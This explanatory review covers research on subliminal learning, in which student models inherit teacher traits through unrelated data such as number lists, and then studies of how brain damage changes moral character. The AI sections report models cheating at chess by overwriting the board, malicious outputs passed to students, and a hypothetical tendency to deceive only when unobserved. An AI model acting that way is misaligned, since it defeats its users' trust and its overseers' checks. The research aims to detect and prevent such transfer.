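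Rounding brought suppressed knowledge back in the unlearning experiments of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, because a rounded copy keeps an approximation of every weight, including those that hold the knowledge. A student trained from scratch instead learns to imitate the model's behaviour after suppression, and has none of the old weights that held the knowledge.

Suppose a chat model has a tendency to deceive people and behaves well only because a restraint suppresses it. Rounding the model's weights might weaken the restraint and expose the tendency. A student trained from scratch on the model's honest answers might learn honesty without acquiring the tendency, so it would be a better model than its teacher even though it is a poor copy.

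Lee and colleagues' results support this hope only in part. Their distillation text included Korean, so the students learned how a suppressed teacher responds to it. If a teacher is honest only when it seems to be observed, and all the distillation prompts look like tests, the training doesn't determine how the student will behave when it seems to be unobserved. If some prompts don't look like tests, the student may learn the dishonesty too. Most students also start from pretrained weights, which have already been shaped by a great deal of human deception in the training text. A language is a large skill that a network can hardly learn by accident, but a disposition may require much less information. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the students picked up a willingness to accept harm from correct answers to science questions, in which a human reader would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

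## Traits that pass to a student through unrelated data

Tang and Yen's student models learned from written answers to science questions, and a disposition can affect how a model words an answer. Students can also pick up dispositions from lists of random numbers, which seem to leave no room for a disposition to show. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, named it subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

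### Learning from numbers

In the basic experiment, a teacher model receives a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to love owls. It continues short lists of numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything else. The student starts as another copy of the same model and trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. Afterwards, it often names the owl as its favourite animal. A control student trains on lists from a teacher without the instruction, to test whether number lists alone would change its answers.

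*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the experiment by Cloud and colleagues on models that anyone can download, because OpenAI no longer offers further training of the GPT-4 models they used. Qwen2.5 7B picked up several animal preferences, and preferences for politicians passed even more strongly. After training on 10,000 lists from a teacher with a strong preference for Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

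The effect varied by animal and by model. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma 3 4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. A simple classifier barely beat chance at telling a teacher's lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 against 0.50.

Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned teachers pass on harmful behaviour in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned Qwen2.5 7B write number lists and trained a student on them. Of the student's answers to ordinary questions, 29.55% were malicious.

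*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) has the best-controlled test of harmful behavior. The teacher, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, played against a chess engine that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Dubiński and colleagues altered the teacher's internal activity so that it cheated in nearly every game. They then trained students to match its next-token probabilities on 100,000 number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unaltered teacher, or of teachers altered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number lists does not by itself make a model cheat.

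### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small step of training changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then takes one small step, Δ_S, that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's on some input. Whatever the input is,

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0.

The dot means multiplying each weight's change in the student by the same weight's change in the teacher, then adding up the products. Since the total cannot be negative, the student cannot move away from the teacher. If the total is positive, a small enough step also makes the student slightly better at whatever the teacher was trained to do.

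The proof is short when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between the two outputs. A small change Δ in the weights changes the output by JΔ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. The teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by JΔ_T, and a training step of size η changes the student's weights by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T. This gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖²,

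which is a square multiplied by a positive number.

Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights, and training then raises the teacher's first weight by 1. If the answer to a number prompt is the first weight plus twice the second, the teacher's answer is 1 higher than the student's. Training the student to match that answer raises its first weight by 0.2 and its second by 0.4, so it acquires a fifth of the teacher's change. If the answer to a second prompt is the first weight minus the second, the student can match both answers only by changing exactly as the teacher did. If no answer depended on the first weight, the student would acquire none of the change.

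The theorem sets no minimum size for the effect, and it covers only one small training step, while real students take hundreds or thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a full course of training, using a small image classifier with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three meaningless spare outputs. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then read digits with an average accuracy of 55%, though it had never trained on images of digits.

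In that experiment, 78% of the steps that improved the student's imitation also improved its digit reading, though the directions that improved each were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). This slight overlap was enough for the student to learn to read digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each step, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

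The theorem's most important assumption is that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Two models with different starting weights give different outputs for many reasons unrelated to owls, and a given weight has a different function in each. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a Qwen student's counting accuracy from 27% to as much as 60%. Nemotron, a student model from another company, scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

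### Transfer between different models

In 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported in *Phantom Transfer* that a preference can pass between model families if the teacher writes ordinary text. Their teacher, Gemma 3 12B, was told to favour a person, country or religion while it briefly answered general questions. They then filtered out answers that seemed to refer to the favourite. The table shows how often three other models, trained on the remaining answers, named the teacher's favourite when asked for their own.

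| Student | Teacher favoured Ronald Reagan | Teacher favoured Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

Control students never named either. The likely explanation is that some meaning got through the filters. For instance, a teacher that favoured the United Kingdom used the British term "bin liners" when listing things people forget to buy for a party, and only a stricter filter caught that answer. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), later work found that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading such data. If so, the transfer is closer to ordinary distillation than to learning from numbers.

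However, subliminal learning does sometimes occur between different models. Feng and colleagues found a weak effect, and Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between models than within one. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) suggests that weak transfer of this kind might occur because separately trained networks come to represent the world in similar ways.

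### What the student learns

The theorem does not directly cover the owl experiment, because an instruction leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fill this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured how the instruction shifts the model's internal activity h:

v = the average, over number prompts x, of [h(x with the trait instruction) − h(x with a neutral instruction)].

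Here, v is a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activity. Adding v to a teacher with no instruction produced lists that passed on the preference. Removing v from an instructed teacher prevented nearly all of the transfer. The students' activity had also shifted in a direction similar to v, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new behaviour.

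On this account, v makes the original model talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns v to predict the numbers therefore starts talking about owls too. In a different model, the vector for owls would affect numbers differently, so a student built from that model would not learn it from the lists. The account also predicts which traits will pass. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding v did not make Qwen name the animal, and no student picked up these preferences.

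Some traits seem to need more than one steering vector. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, an arbitrary function that no model could have met before. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary questions. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A steering vector fitted directly to the task did as well as the student on whole-number inputs like those in the teacher's training. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's figure fell to 11% and the student's to 29%.

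Liu and colleagues describe how the shift builds up. They score each list r, written in reply to a prompt p, by how much the trait instruction raises its probability:

G(p, r) = log P(r given p and the trait instruction) − the average of log P(r given p and a neutral instruction).

Individual lists can score above or below zero, but those from an instructed teacher have a positive average because the teacher chose the numbers under that instruction. A list's score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on it would move the student toward the trait. When ten students each trained for 200 steps on lists with similar scores, the correlation between average score and total movement rose to between 0.77 and 0.85, partly because averaging removes noise. Penalizing movement in the trait's direction cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy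 on the number task, so the movement seems to cause the behaviour.

The student may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental setting, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, the other trait came from the same group as the teacher's, such as a similar colour. A test for only the teacher's exact trait would therefore miss some of what the student has learned.

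### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can take. They found that preferences passed to the student best at middle ranks and did not pass at all when they trained every weight.

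Feng and colleagues trace the first result to a single learning rate for all ranks, which left the lowest ranks almost untrained. With the best rate for each rank, the lowest rank gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a correction of rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change every weight. With 500,000 lists, the unrestricted student also acquired a strong preference. They suggest that a liking for cats is a simple change that helps predict all the lists, so a student with little room to memorise individual lists, or with too many lists to memorise, is more likely to learn it.

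A more limited form of copying passed on the teacher's simple preferences instead of filtering them out. Damaging the models also failed to filter them out. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

Another of Nief and colleagues' findings still holds, that the preference usually appears only under the system prompt used in the student's training. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under Qwen's usual prompt and 12.9% with no prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. Another, trained under a prompt calling it ChatGPT, named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's.

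A preference can also arise without a teacher. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), Long and Paulo trained models on truly random numbers and changed the models' favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of the training loss. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs of one model, so no number has a general link to a particular animal.

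### Detecting an unknown trait

Reading the lists does not reveal the trait, but the model that wrote them can help identify it. The teacher's instruction should make its lists more probable than any other instruction would. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) therefore search for the instruction that best predicts the data. In 18 of 20 runs on animal data, the search found an instruction that named the right animal. It sometimes succeeded with lists that had not changed their student, and training on those lists with different methods could then bring out the preference. The absence of a trait in a student therefore does not prove that its training data are harmless.

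Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look at the weights instead. They have one teacher write data for several unrelated tasks, train a student on each, and compare how the students' weights changed. The tasks call on different skills, but the teacher's trait should affect every student by about the same amount. The estimated direction of the trait is

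u ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between tasks. Multiplying by the inverse of S shrinks the directions that vary most. When Egan and colleagues exaggerated the result, the model began to mention its hidden favourite animal in answers about other subjects, and subtracting it suppressed the preference. The method always returns some direction, so a person has to check whether it is a trait or a skill.

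In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified nearly every student's trait from that student's weights alone. When they used a student to interpret an image generator's prompts, the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often.

### From favourite animals to values

Subliminal learning can add a disposition to a copy even as the copy loses ability. In van der Weijden and colleagues' animal experiments, the Qwen students' rate of valid answers to the favourite-animal question fell from 99% to about half, yet many had acquired their teacher's preference. Someone who chose those number lists for their content could have passed on the preference without meaning to. The theorem applies equally to good and bad traits, but researchers have mostly tested animal preferences and bad behaviour. The best evidence for a good trait still comes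 from Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher, whose students were trained on its written answers.

A model gives up nothing by naming a favourite animal, but a value matters most when it conflicts with another of the model's goals. A preference also isn't reliable if it disappears under a different system prompt. The chess experiment comes closer to testing values, because the students had to choose between losing and cheating, and act on that choice over many steps.

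Dubiński and colleagues also showed that a student can learn a conditional behavior. Their teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. After training on number lists the teacher had generated, students answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name from the teacher's training, and never when it contained a man's name or no name. A tendency to lie only when nobody seems to be watching might pass to a student in the same way.

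Each of these students started from the same weights as its teacher, so it already shared nearly all of the teacher's values, and the lists of numbers only had to pass on the difference. Even the cheating was not entirely new, since the original model already tried to cheat in about one game in nine.

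## Brain damage that changes moral character

Like the student models in those experiments, a person with a brain injury usually keeps most of what was there before. In a few patients, the injury seems to affect mainly character. The best known is EVR, an accountant. He was 35, married with two children and a leader in his community when surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of those lobes.

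### Patient EVR

EVR's intelligence and memory still tested above average, but *Executive function in high-functioning autism* recounts that he drifted from job to job, divorced twice in two years, and went bankrupt after joining a risky business venture with someone of doubtful reputation. He could spend two hours choosing a restaurant. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985 and coined the term "acquired sociopathy" for changes like his. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) says the term distinguishes him from people who never learn acceptable behaviour, since EVR had learned it and followed it for most of his life.

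In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave, and found that his social and moral knowledge was intact in the laboratory. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, a review, reports that other patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, also know the social rules. They understand the rules of reversal tests, in which a choice that used to earn a reward starts to bring a loss, but they are slow to change their choice. The worse they do on these tests, the more disinhibited they tend to be in ordinary life. Perhaps EVR also knew what would go wrong and did it anyway.

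It is less clear that EVR's values changed. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues define sociopathy as a lasting disregard for the rights of others, yet their entry for him lists poor decisions, lost jobs, bankruptcy, two divorces and indecision. He hurt himself at least as much as anyone else. He couldn't settle on a restaurant, so he may still have cared about honesty and his children but been unable to turn that into a plan.

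Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, is an older and more famous case. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull and the front of his brain. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, repeat the standard account, in which a responsible and well-liked man stopped caring about other people's feelings and his commitments to them. It is unclear how long this lasted. The review of frontotemporal dementia places the changes in the acute phase after the accident, and Gage later drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years, which he could hardly have done without being reliable and reasonably civil.

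### Judgements about harm

In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues put moral dilemmas to six patients with vmPFC damage. In hard cases where they would have to do the harm themselves, the patients were more likely than other people to choose the utilitarian option of harming one person to save several. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of this and later studies, reports that such patients also make these decisions faster and with a weaker bodily response, measured from sweat on the skin. On milder questions, such as whether to cheat on one's taxes, they usually answer as healthy people do.

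The result suggests that the patients feel less aversion to doing harm with their own hands, which would be a change in values. It is poor evidence of lost moral knowledge, because a utilitarian answer isn't a mistake and many philosophers defend it. Not all brain damage has this effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory, approved of harming one person to save several less often than healthy people did, and had a stronger bodily response.

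Patients with vmPFC damage also tend to neglect intentions. Suppose a man cuts the brake cable of his neighbour's car, but the neighbour takes the bus that day. Most people condemn him for the attempt. The patients are more lenient because they judge mainly by the outcome. Their moral knowledge is therefore not quite as intact as EVR's results suggest, since they can state the norms but may weigh a particular case differently.

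### Working for somebody else

Answering a moral dilemma requires no sacrifice from the patient. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would make a physical effort to help a stranger. It compared 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 40 people with no brain damage. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle at 30 to 70% of their full strength for two to ten credits. The credits were worth real money, which went to the participant on half of the trials and to an anonymous person, whom the participant had met only in disguise, on the other half.

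The vmPFC patients earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did. For the stranger, they earned 27% less than healthy people and 24% less than patients with damage elsewhere. The choices fit a model in which effort E reduces the worth of a reward R:

worth = R − K × E².

K measures how much a person minds effort, and each participant has one K for working for themselves and another for working for the stranger. The K for themselves was almost the same in both groups of patients, but the K for the stranger was about 2.2 times as high in those with vmPFC damage. Suppose a patient with damage elsewhere treats a certain squeeze for the stranger as if it took two credits off the reward. An offer of four credits is then worth two, which is more than the one credit for resting. For a typical vmPFC patient, the same squeeze would take off about 4.4 credits, so the offer would be worth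 less than zero.

The patients also sometimes failed to help after deciding to. When they chose to work for the stranger, they squeezed hard enough 87% of the time, compared with 95% when they worked for themselves. For healthy people, the rates were 97% and 98%. The patients clearly had the strength, so this looks like weak motivation. But the difference is one of degree, because all three groups were less willing to work for the stranger than for themselves.

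Patients with damage on the inner surface of the vmPFC were less willing to help, while those with damage further to the side were more willing than other vmPFC patients. The total size of the injury did not predict these differences, much as the size of a rounding error did not predict which way Kaya's models would shift. Two patients with "vmPFC damage" in their records may therefore have changed in different directions.

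### Choosing empathy

In a September 2026 study, Scheffer and colleagues asked whether such patients avoid thinking about other people's feelings. They tested 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 13 with damage elsewhere, and 16 healthy people. In one task, participants chose between two decks of cards 40 times, each time before seeing a picture of a refugee child. Choosing one deck meant focusing on the child's feelings, and choosing the other meant describing the child's appearance. In a second task, they chose between judging how another person would react to a picture and reporting their own reaction. The table shows how often each group chose the empathic deck.

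| Group | Child's feelings rather than appearance | Other person's reaction rather than own |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 47% | 33% |
| Damage elsewhere | 44% | 33% |
| No brain damage | 37% | 31% |

Scheffer and colleagues had predicted that the vmPFC patients would choose empathy less often. They did not, which makes it unlikely that the patients find other people's feelings uninteresting or unpleasant and avoid them when they can. But avoiding other people's feelings is only one way to "stop caring". *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of vmPFC research, distinguishes between the value people place on others, on outcomes that benefit others, and on following social norms. The patients in Lockwood's study placed less value on outcomes that benefited a stranger. A person could be willing to think about a child's sadness but make no effort to relieve it.

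Every trial in Scheffer's study also reminded the patients that somebody had feelings. Scheffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment without such a reminder, in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person in a game. Healthy people gave more to a partner who they believed was suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not. Scheffer and colleagues warn that these patients tend to "talk a good game" in the laboratory.

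Equal choices also may not reflect equal concern. Healthy people found it clearly harder to focus on a child's feelings than to describe the child, which may be why they avoided focusing on feelings. The vmPFC patients reported little difference in effort, so choosing empathy may have been easier for them. Their 47% is also close to what picking decks at random would give, although their 33% in the second task is not. The groups were small, and the first column of the table is compatible with vmPFC patients choosing empathy as much as 13 percentage points less often than the other patients.

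### Damage in childhood

EVR had lived an ordinary social life for three decades before he lost part of his vmPFC. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage as babies, one at 3 months and the other at 15 months. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues summarise their histories. The first had a high IQ but was disruptive at school, lost several jobs, and according to his parents showed little guilt, empathy or fear. The second lied and stole, hardly responded to punishment, and as a young mother was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people with vmPFC damage from childhood endorse more self-serving harm and rule-breaking in imaginary cases than people who suffer it as adults.

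*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes one such child, B.W., a 14-year-old boy whose left vmPFC was malformed from birth. He had normal intelligence and caring parents. From the age of six he stole, lied and manipulated his friends, and later he set fires. After his father restrained him one evening, he waited until the next day and hit his father from behind with a wrench. His parents' answers to a questionnaire about psychopathic traits gave him a score of 32 and three of his siblings scores of 10 or 11.

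B.W. approached moral dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid getting into trouble, as much younger children typically do. Yet he passed a simpler test of moral knowledge. Like his siblings, he judged that hurting someone is worse than breaking a convention. He knew which acts were wrong, but at least some of the usual reasons were missing. He said one shouldn't punch a person in the face because it causes pain, but that one shouldn't break a playground swing because one might get detention.

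Two adults with damage of similar size in the same place had mild problems or none. Boes and colleagues suggest that adults can fall back on what they learned while the vmPFC was working. Another possibility is that distant parts of the brain need signals from the vmPFC to develop normally, so early damage there could impair more of the brain than the scan shows. A comparison of one boy with two adults can't settle this, especially since B.W. also had epilepsy and abnormal cells in his left amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

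Not every child with frontal damage grows up callous. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a well-mannered nine-year-old boy who became disobedient and quarrelsome after he was struck on the head by an iron bar at a sawmill. At 40, he was a civil servant. He had punched his teenage son in front of the son's friends, for little reason, and then had suicidal thoughts. He had also attacked his own friends, and he avoided asking their forgiveness because he feared that a reproach would make him lose control again. He seems to have still cared about other people but lost the restraint that would have stopped him from hurting them.

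Even a single child can be hard to classify. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* reports that GC, an eight-year-old with damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes, had largely kept the ability to deal with emotions and social situations. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues list what appears to be the same child as a case of acquired sociopathy, because GC was impulsive and aggressive toward other children and the school expelled GC. Williams, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, note that many such problems become evident only when patients leave the structured setting of a hospital and have to organise their own lives.

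### Frontotemporal dementia

In behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), nerve cells die in the frontal lobes, including the vmPFC, and in the front of the temporal lobes. Early signs include apathy, loss of empathy, tactless or impulsive behaviour, repetitive habits and changes in eating. Patients often don't notice anything is wrong. Alzheimer's disease usually starts near the hippocampus and affects memory first, so comparing the two diseases helps separate changes of character from the general effects of dementia.

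*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included people with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD). These patients gave more utilitarian answers than healthy people, while those with Alzheimer's disease typically kept their aversion to causing harm. People with bvFTD also judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently and accidents more harshly. In one of the studies, 37 patients had deficits in several aspects of empathy. Poor planning and trouble reading other people seemed to account for most of these deficits, but not for the patients' lack of concern for others. That study's healthy comparison group was on average 11 years younger, which weakens the result.

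The review covers judgements more than conduct, because Capitani and colleagues left out studies that looked only at cheating. Researchers have studied conduct through medical files, questionnaires for relatives and police records. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 such studies. The table gives the average share of patients who showed "criminal risk behaviour".

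| Disease | Patients | Share with criminal risk behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| bvFTD | 339 | 53% |
| Semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, a related dementia that affects language | 191 | 35% |
| Vascular or mixed dementia | 227 | 17% |
| Huntington's disease | 312 | 16% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 223,169 | 12% |
| Parkinsonian diseases | 10,727 | 6% |

The category includes theft and assault, but also traffic violations and urinating in public, and most of the offences were minor. Some studies counted any incident in a patient's file and others only contacts with the police, so the percentages for different diseases are not strictly comparable. When Schroeter and colleagues used only studies that had measured bvFTD and Alzheimer's disease in the same way, the odds of such behaviour were still about eight times as high in bvFTD. Most of the patients with frontotemporal dementia who broke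 the law had no earlier record.

Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, studied Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed from brain tissue. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* reports that 42% of the patients with frontotemporal dementia and 15% of those with Alzheimer's disease had offended. Among the patients who offended, 82% of those with frontotemporal dementia did so repeatedly, compared with 53% of those with Alzheimer's.

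The same offence can have different causes in Alzheimer's disease and behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD). *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease*, a German review, attributes most offences by people with Alzheimer's to situations they can no longer cope with. For example, they forget to pay a bill or cause an accident at a confusing junction. Those offences are evidence of lost ability. Memory is still fairly good in early bvFTD, so forgetting is a poor explanation for offences at that stage.

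Offending also falls as the disease advances. In a Finnish study of about 90,000 people with dementia, which Schroeter and colleagues discuss, those with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease committed more crimes than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, the number of crimes fell by up to half, and most groups of patients then committed fewer than the general population. Presumably this was because families had begun to supervise them and many were becoming too ill to offend, not because their values had recovered.

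### Injuries in different places

People have also turned to crime after damage outside the vmPFC, such as in the temporal lobes or deep in the brain. Researchers use lesion network mapping to look for what these injuries have in common. Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues (2021), in *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders*, applied it to 19 published cases in which a sexual interest in children appeared after the onset of a brain disease. They traced each patient's injury onto a standard map of the brain. Then they used scans of 100 healthy people at rest to find the regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at the same spot. This gave them a map, for each patient, of the regions the injury might have disturbed at a distance. Finally, they overlaid the maps to find the regions that most patients shared.

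Ryan Darby and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to people whose criminal behaviour began after a brain injury. The injuries were in different places but were connected to the same network of regions. If that is right, moral conduct depends on several regions working together, and damage to any of them, or to the links between them, can disturb it. Berretta, Manni and Soligo emphasise the links in *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior* (2026), arguing that a blow to the head can tear the long fibres that connect distant regions, which leaves the amygdala over-reactive and without control from the frontal lobes. Their account is mainly about provoked aggression, so it describes a loss of restraint more than a change in what the patient wants.

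The maps are indirect evidence because they show how healthy brains are connected, and nobody has measured the patients' own connections before and after the injury. Some of the agreement between patients can also come from the procedure. People with bvFTD have no single injury to trace, so Scarpazza and colleagues used one map of the damage typical of the disease for all of them, and their results were bound to match. A region with many connections will also appear in the results for almost any set of injuries, so researchers have to show that the network is absent or weaker in patients with other symptoms.

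### Behaviour that stopped after surgery

In 2003, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old man with a tumour in the right orbitofrontal cortex. He had begun to act on a sexual interest in children, and he propositioned women on the medical staff during an examination. He knew that his behaviour was wrong, but said that "the pleasure principle overrode" his restraint. The behaviour stopped after surgeons removed the tumour and returned when the tumour grew back.

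This sequence is better evidence that the tumour caused the change than a single change after an injury would be, since that could have had another cause. It also suggests that the tumour had interfered with the man's restraint without destroying it, because an operation can't restore lost values. Writers on the case disagree about whether the desire was new. Scarpazza and colleagues classify him as having had no such interest before his illness, while De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues say that the tumour probably worsened an existing interest. If so, he had wanted the same things for years without acting on them, and the tumour mainly changed his conduct.

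De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues list a similar case, a five-year-old boy who attacked other children and tried to drop a brick on an adult's head. His antisocial behaviour ended after surgery. Scarpazza and colleagues mention a second man whose sexual behaviour toward children receded with treatment. He had a tumour at the base of the skull that pressed on the orbitofrontal cortex.

### How typical the cases are

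De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues found only 85 usable cases of acquired sociopathy in the medical literature up to April 2018, which they call surprisingly few for such a long record. They chose the cases by behaviour, so their collection cannot be used to estimate how often a given injury leads to sociopathy. Suppose 1,000 people have vmPFC damage, 20 of them turn to crime, and doctors publish only those 20 cases. Every published patient would be an offender, even though only 2% of the people with the damage turned to crime.

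Many of the 85 committed no reported crime. Their entries list blunted emotions, bad decisions or poor planning, as EVR's does. Boes and colleagues also note that people who suffer vmPFC damage as adults are generally not overtly violent or criminal. Larger and less selected groups of patients tend to show milder changes, such as reduced empathy, which can wreck a marriage but rarely leads to a case report. Williams and colleagues cite a study of 89 people with head injuries in which 61% reported that they seldom shared other people's emotions, compared with 31% of a healthy group.

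Some of the published histories are weak evidence that brain damage changed moral character, even in the patients they describe. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues required a normal personality before the injury, yet one of their patients, injured at 53, had avoided school from an early age and was known in his birthplace as "the Failure". Another man was overactive after his accident but otherwise behaved normally for years. He began to steal only when his wife left him and he fell into bad company. The injury may have made him easier to lead astray, but it did not by itself make him steal.

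The survey also cites patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes who showed no sign of sociopathy. The injury hardly affected the work or social life of others, and a few even seemed to benefit from it.

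## Brain damage that leaves moral character intact

Some people lose most of their memory, or even half of their brain, and still seem to treat others much as they did before. Kent Cochrane, a Canadian whom researchers called K.C., suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981. WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* reports that he could no longer remember events from his past or predict those in his future. When the neuroscientist Endel Tulving asked what he would do the next day, Cochrane described his state of mind as "blank". Yet he seemed able to consider the distant outcomes of his behaviour, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*.

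### People who cannot recall their own past

The same review describes H.M., the best-known patient with amnesia, who lost most of both hippocampi in an operation for epilepsy. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, called him courteous and altruistic, with high personal moral standards. When she asked about William Scoville, the surgeon whose operation had caused his amnesia, H.M. said he was glad that what Scoville had learned from him had helped others. This is one researcher's impression, and nobody examined his values thoroughly. He also lived under other people's care, which gave him few chances to wrong anyone.

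McCormick and colleagues tested five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after an immune disease of the brain. The men remembered much less of their own lives than healthy people do, but their reasoning, language and mood were normal. They and 11 healthy men read short cases and said whether they would carry out the action described. The table shows how often each group said yes.

| Kind of case | Example | Hippocampal damage | Healthy |
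|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | Keep the cash from a lost wallet | 55% | 60% |
| Personal, with an easy answer | Leave a bleeding man by the road to protect the car's upholstery | 0% | 3% |
| Personal, with a hard choice | Shoot a dying sailor so that the rest of a submarine's crew have enough oxygen | 34% | 65% |

The two groups differed only on the hard choices, where the patients were more reluctant to kill. Healthy men said they had first recoiled from the act and then pictured the lives it would save. The patients mostly reported a gut feeling against harming anyone, and they seldom pictured the scene. McCormick and colleagues conclude that the patients kept the ordinary aversion to harm but lost an ability that usually tempers it. If so, their answers changed because they lost that ability, although the evidence is partly the patients' own account of how they decided.

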